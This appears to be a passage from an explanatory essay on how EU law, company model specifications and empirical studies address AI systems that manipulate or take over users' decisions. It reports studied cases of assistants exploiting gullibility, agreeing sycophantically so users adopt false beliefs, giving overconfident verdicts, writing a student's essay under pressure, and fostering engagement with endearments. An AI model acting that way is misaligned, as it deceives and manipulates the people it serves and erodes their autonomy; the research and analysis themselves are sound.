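Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lists banned practices, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from a German regulator, treats the ban as covering only systems that meet all of these conditions.

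The half-price dessert offer at a quarter to nine would probably be lawful under this article. It reaches the meal assistant's user when she is least able to think it over, but a brownie she later regrets is unlikely to count as significant harm. The ban depends on harm, which Carroll and colleagues considered the most contested element of manipulation.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, with or without a hidden technique. It also requires significant harm, and it applies only to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A lender whose AI picked out people in desperate debt and sold them ruinous loans could fall under it. The listed causes do not include temporary tiredness or the gullibility that the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues learned to exploit.

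The rule on crime comes closest to banning a prediction outright. It forbids anyone from using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human judgement that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban limits inference, but only in those two settings. A shop could use AI to detect which of its customers are unhappy without breaking this rule.

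The ban on social scoring most clearly separates a prediction from its use. It covers scores built from "known, inferred or predicted" personal characteristics, but only where the score leads to certain kinds of bad treatment, such as bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. A meal company may therefore estimate how impulsive a customer is from her late-night orders. If a landlord used that score to refuse her a flat, the ban could apply.

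The law firm Arthur Cox summarizes the European Commission's guidelines on these bans in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. According to the summary, using AI to tailor advertising to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative if the advertiser complies with other laws. Its examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm include one that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Someone who thinks people should have the final say over their own habits would object to that system even if it improved people's health.

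### Amendments and enforcement

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment did not change the existing bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, predicting crime or inferring emotions.

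It did change who enforces them. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A complaint about a chatbot from OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore go to the AI Office, but one about a meal company that rents a model from either of them would normally go to a national regulator.

As of April 2026, nobody had reported a formal enforcement action under Article 5, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). National regulators were not due to gain the power to impose fines until August. So for the first 18 months of the bans, companies had the Commission's guidelines but no fines or published cases to show how much harm counts as significant.

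### What data protection law adds

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system can fall outside the bans in Article 5 and still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict their health, preferences, behaviour or finances. It allows profiling, but a company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, and may collect only the data it needs for a stated purpose.

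The conditions are stricter for sensitive facts, including health, religion and sexual orientation. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals such a fact can also count as sensitive. A meal company would probably need a customer's explicit consent to infer that she was pregnant from the lack of sushi and wine in her orders.

People also have an absolute right to object to profiling for direct marketing. If the meal assistant's user objected, the company would have to stop using her profile to send dessert offers, however little harm they did. But she would first have to know about the profiling and object to it, and the company could still use the same forecast to fill her cart.

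Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Companies may make them only if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the decision. This partly answers Matsumi and Solove's complaint that nobody can prove a forecast wrong in advance, because a borrower can contest the refusal without disproving the forecast.

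In 2023 the Court of Justice extended this protection to a German agency's credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Whether the protection covers the agency's scoring therefore depends on how the lender uses the score.

Consumer law is the main law covering companies that act before a customer has chosen. Under EU rules, a customer does not have to pay for goods she did not order, so the fried chicken sent unasked would be free. If the company only fills her cart and waits for her tap, the rule does not apply, because she still places the order.

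| Limit | Examples in EU law | What probably stays lawful |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collecting only what a stated purpose requires | Keeping a year of orders if the service needs them |
| Inference | No inferring emotions at work or in education; strict conditions for sensitive facts | Concluding that she orders dessert when tired |
| Use | No significantly harmful manipulation; no profiling for direct marketing once she objects | Timing a dessert offer for when she is hungry, until she objects |
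| Pre-emption | No charge for goods she did not order; limits on significant automated decisions | Filling her cart before she opens the app |

The 2026 amendment leaves the GDPR in force but widens an exception for sensitive data. Companies may process such data to find and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and they meet certain conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. One drawback of data limits is that a company with no data on its users' ethnicity or religion will find it hard to check whether its assistant serves some groups worse than others.

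### What companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave. Unlike the AI Act, neither makes its protections depend on significant harm.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and good arguments but may not exploit their psychological weaknesses. Anthropic also gives Claude a test for covert influence: if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but they may not use it against their customers, for example by having it create false urgency.

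The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model to steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts. The model may point out that a request seems to conflict with what a user is trying to achieve, but it should leave the decision to her. It should not encourage her to withdraw from other people or rely on it emotionally. When it acts on her behalf, it should stay within the scope they have agreed and take care over actions that are hard to undo. This limits pre-emption, so a meal assistant that followed the rule would not place an order the user had not authorised.

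The Model Spec also bars content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or group, but it allows political persuasion written for a general audience. In the British experiments, personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive, which suggests that this rule addresses the smaller part of the problem.

Anthropic considers it acceptable for people to depend on Claude if they would endorse that dependence on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said she wants to improve should get help with learning. To tell them apart, Claude has to remember what each has said or infer what each would endorse. This rule protects autonomy by using a model of the person, so a strict limit on such models would make it harder to follow.

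Neither document limits how accurate a model's picture of its user can be, though OpenAI says that personalisation may not override its more important rules. Companies handle memory mostly through product settings that let people delete what an assistant has stored or switch its memory off. These settings resemble the editable user models described earlier, but they usually show stored facts, not the guesses a model makes as it reads.

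The documents also govern only what the models do. An ordinary scheduling program at the meal company could send her the dessert offer without any language model breaking a rule.

### What people hand over in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic. They studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated three kinds of risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe: distorted beliefs, value judgements left to the AI, and actions against the person's own values.

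The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be more than one level off only in the severe cases. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as precise counts.

Severe risk of distorted beliefs was the most common severe category, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of the other two risks were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Rates varied widely by topic. Moderate or severe risk of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those on health. In software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use, the rate was below 1 per cent.

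These figures measure the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were less common. People seemed to have adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (roughly 720 in this sample) and to have acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270). The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could detect regret only if the person returned to the same conversation and expressed it.

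In most of the risky conversations, people asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write next, and it answered. Claude seldom invented facts. More often it agreed emphatically with what people already believed, and some of them then built further beliefs on its agreement. An assistant needs very little predictive skill to agree in this way because people have just told it what they hope to hear, so deleting its profile of them would not prevent it.

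Sharma and colleagues do not count deference as a loss in itself. A woman who asks Claude to write a difficult message, reads it and sends it gladly has made her own decision. On their account, she has lost something if the message does not reflect her values. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone who had Claude write one message was having it write most of their messages months later.

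### How models behave under pressure

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of tests with simulated users. They tested ten models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, xAI's Grok 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, and the Chinese models Qwen3.8 27B, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They turned 26 existing and new benchmarks into 809 criteria. The criteria describe helpful behaviours, such as encouraging a user to examine her own reasoning, and harmful ones, such as making a value judgement for her.

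The researchers wrote three scenarios for each criterion and adapted each scenario for a teenager and an adult. This produced 48,540 conversations across the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six turns and tried to provoke a failure. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the behaviour had occurred.

| Group of criteria | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
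| All 809 | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Adapted from HumanAgencyBench | 72.7% | 45.8% |
| Giving information without taking over the decision | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Helping someone think without doing it for her | 51.9% | 22.9% |

HumanAgencyBench, an older test that Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, measures whether assistants support their users' agency, for example by leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating her values. In the ImpactBench version, recent models do fairly well at supporting users' agency but undermine it more than half the time.

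In one conversation, a simulated user was choosing between a secure but dull job and a better one in another city. GPT-5.6 Terra first offered a way to compare them. When the user grew impatient and demanded a definite answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." After the user challenged this, it said its answer had been too certain. In another conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in".

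The student's case counts more clearly against the models, because she may have given up learning that she wanted from the course. The job seeker asked for a recommendation, got one and could still ignore it. On Enoch's account of sovereignty she lost nothing, and an assistant that kept refusing to answer might have shown her less respect. The stronger complaint in her case is that the model expressed confidence it did not have, which could have misled her about how clear the choice was.

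ImpactBench cannot show how often these failures happen in daily life, because the simulated users were trying to cause them. The team's own experts reviewed a sample of conversations and judged that 71 per cent put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The scores also depend on an AI judge. In a separate review of four criteria, the judge agreed with the majority of outside experts 83 per cent of the time, but pairs of those experts agreed only 44 to 73 per cent of the time, depending on the criterion. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, also scored its own conversations and those of GPT-5.6 Terra. These two models had the highest overall scores, and a judge from the same family may have favoured them.

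No model passed any test of avoiding intrusion into a user's planning, but Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring before they blame the models. They also tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the memory and settings of a finished product. An assistant with a year of stored conversations might have done better by using what it had learned about the user's goals, or worse by using what it had learned about how to persuade her.

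### From written rules to behaviour

The companies' written rules and their models' behaviour differ most clearly on engagement. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only because they get real value from it, and OpenAI warns against emotional reliance. Yet the ten models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7 per cent of the relevant tests. That criterion may be too strict, since a polite offer of further help could count as an invitation. The models also avoided pet names and endearments in only 13.3 per cent of tests, which is harder to excuse.

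Written rules may still help. The four models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoided harmful behaviour in 60 to 68 per cent of all tests, while DeepSeek V4 Flash did so in 30 per cent. But larger budgets or better training could explain that difference just as easily. A fairer test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained on the rules and one not.

Users do not reliably reward a model for following such rules, which is part of the difficulty. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 rated conversations and found that potentially harmful ones got above-average ratings, whichever of the three kinds of risk they posed, even when people seemed to have adopted a false belief as a result. Ratings fell well below average only when there were signs that someone had acted, or made a value judgement, against their own values.

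People seem to give low ratings once they notice a loss of autonomy, but when they give a thumbs up, it is usually before then. The low ratings are also partly due to the method, because the researchers identified many of these cases from the regret that people expressed. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained answer, though some might have preferred it.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times and kept the answer that the preference model used in training scored highest. Selecting answers this way had little effect on how often Claude took over. Training on such scores may not make an assistant more domineering, but it would not correct one that already was. A company that wants its model to follow rules on autonomy has to reward that behavior directly.

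One way to do so would be to ask people for a second rating a week later, once they have sent the message or turned down the job. Sharma and colleagues also suggest assistants that check in with users from time to time, and personalised ones that remember what each user values. If the meal assistant had a record of what its user said on Sunday, it could detect when its suggestions were leading her away from that. All three ideas depend on keeping information about users, which a strict limit on data would prevent.
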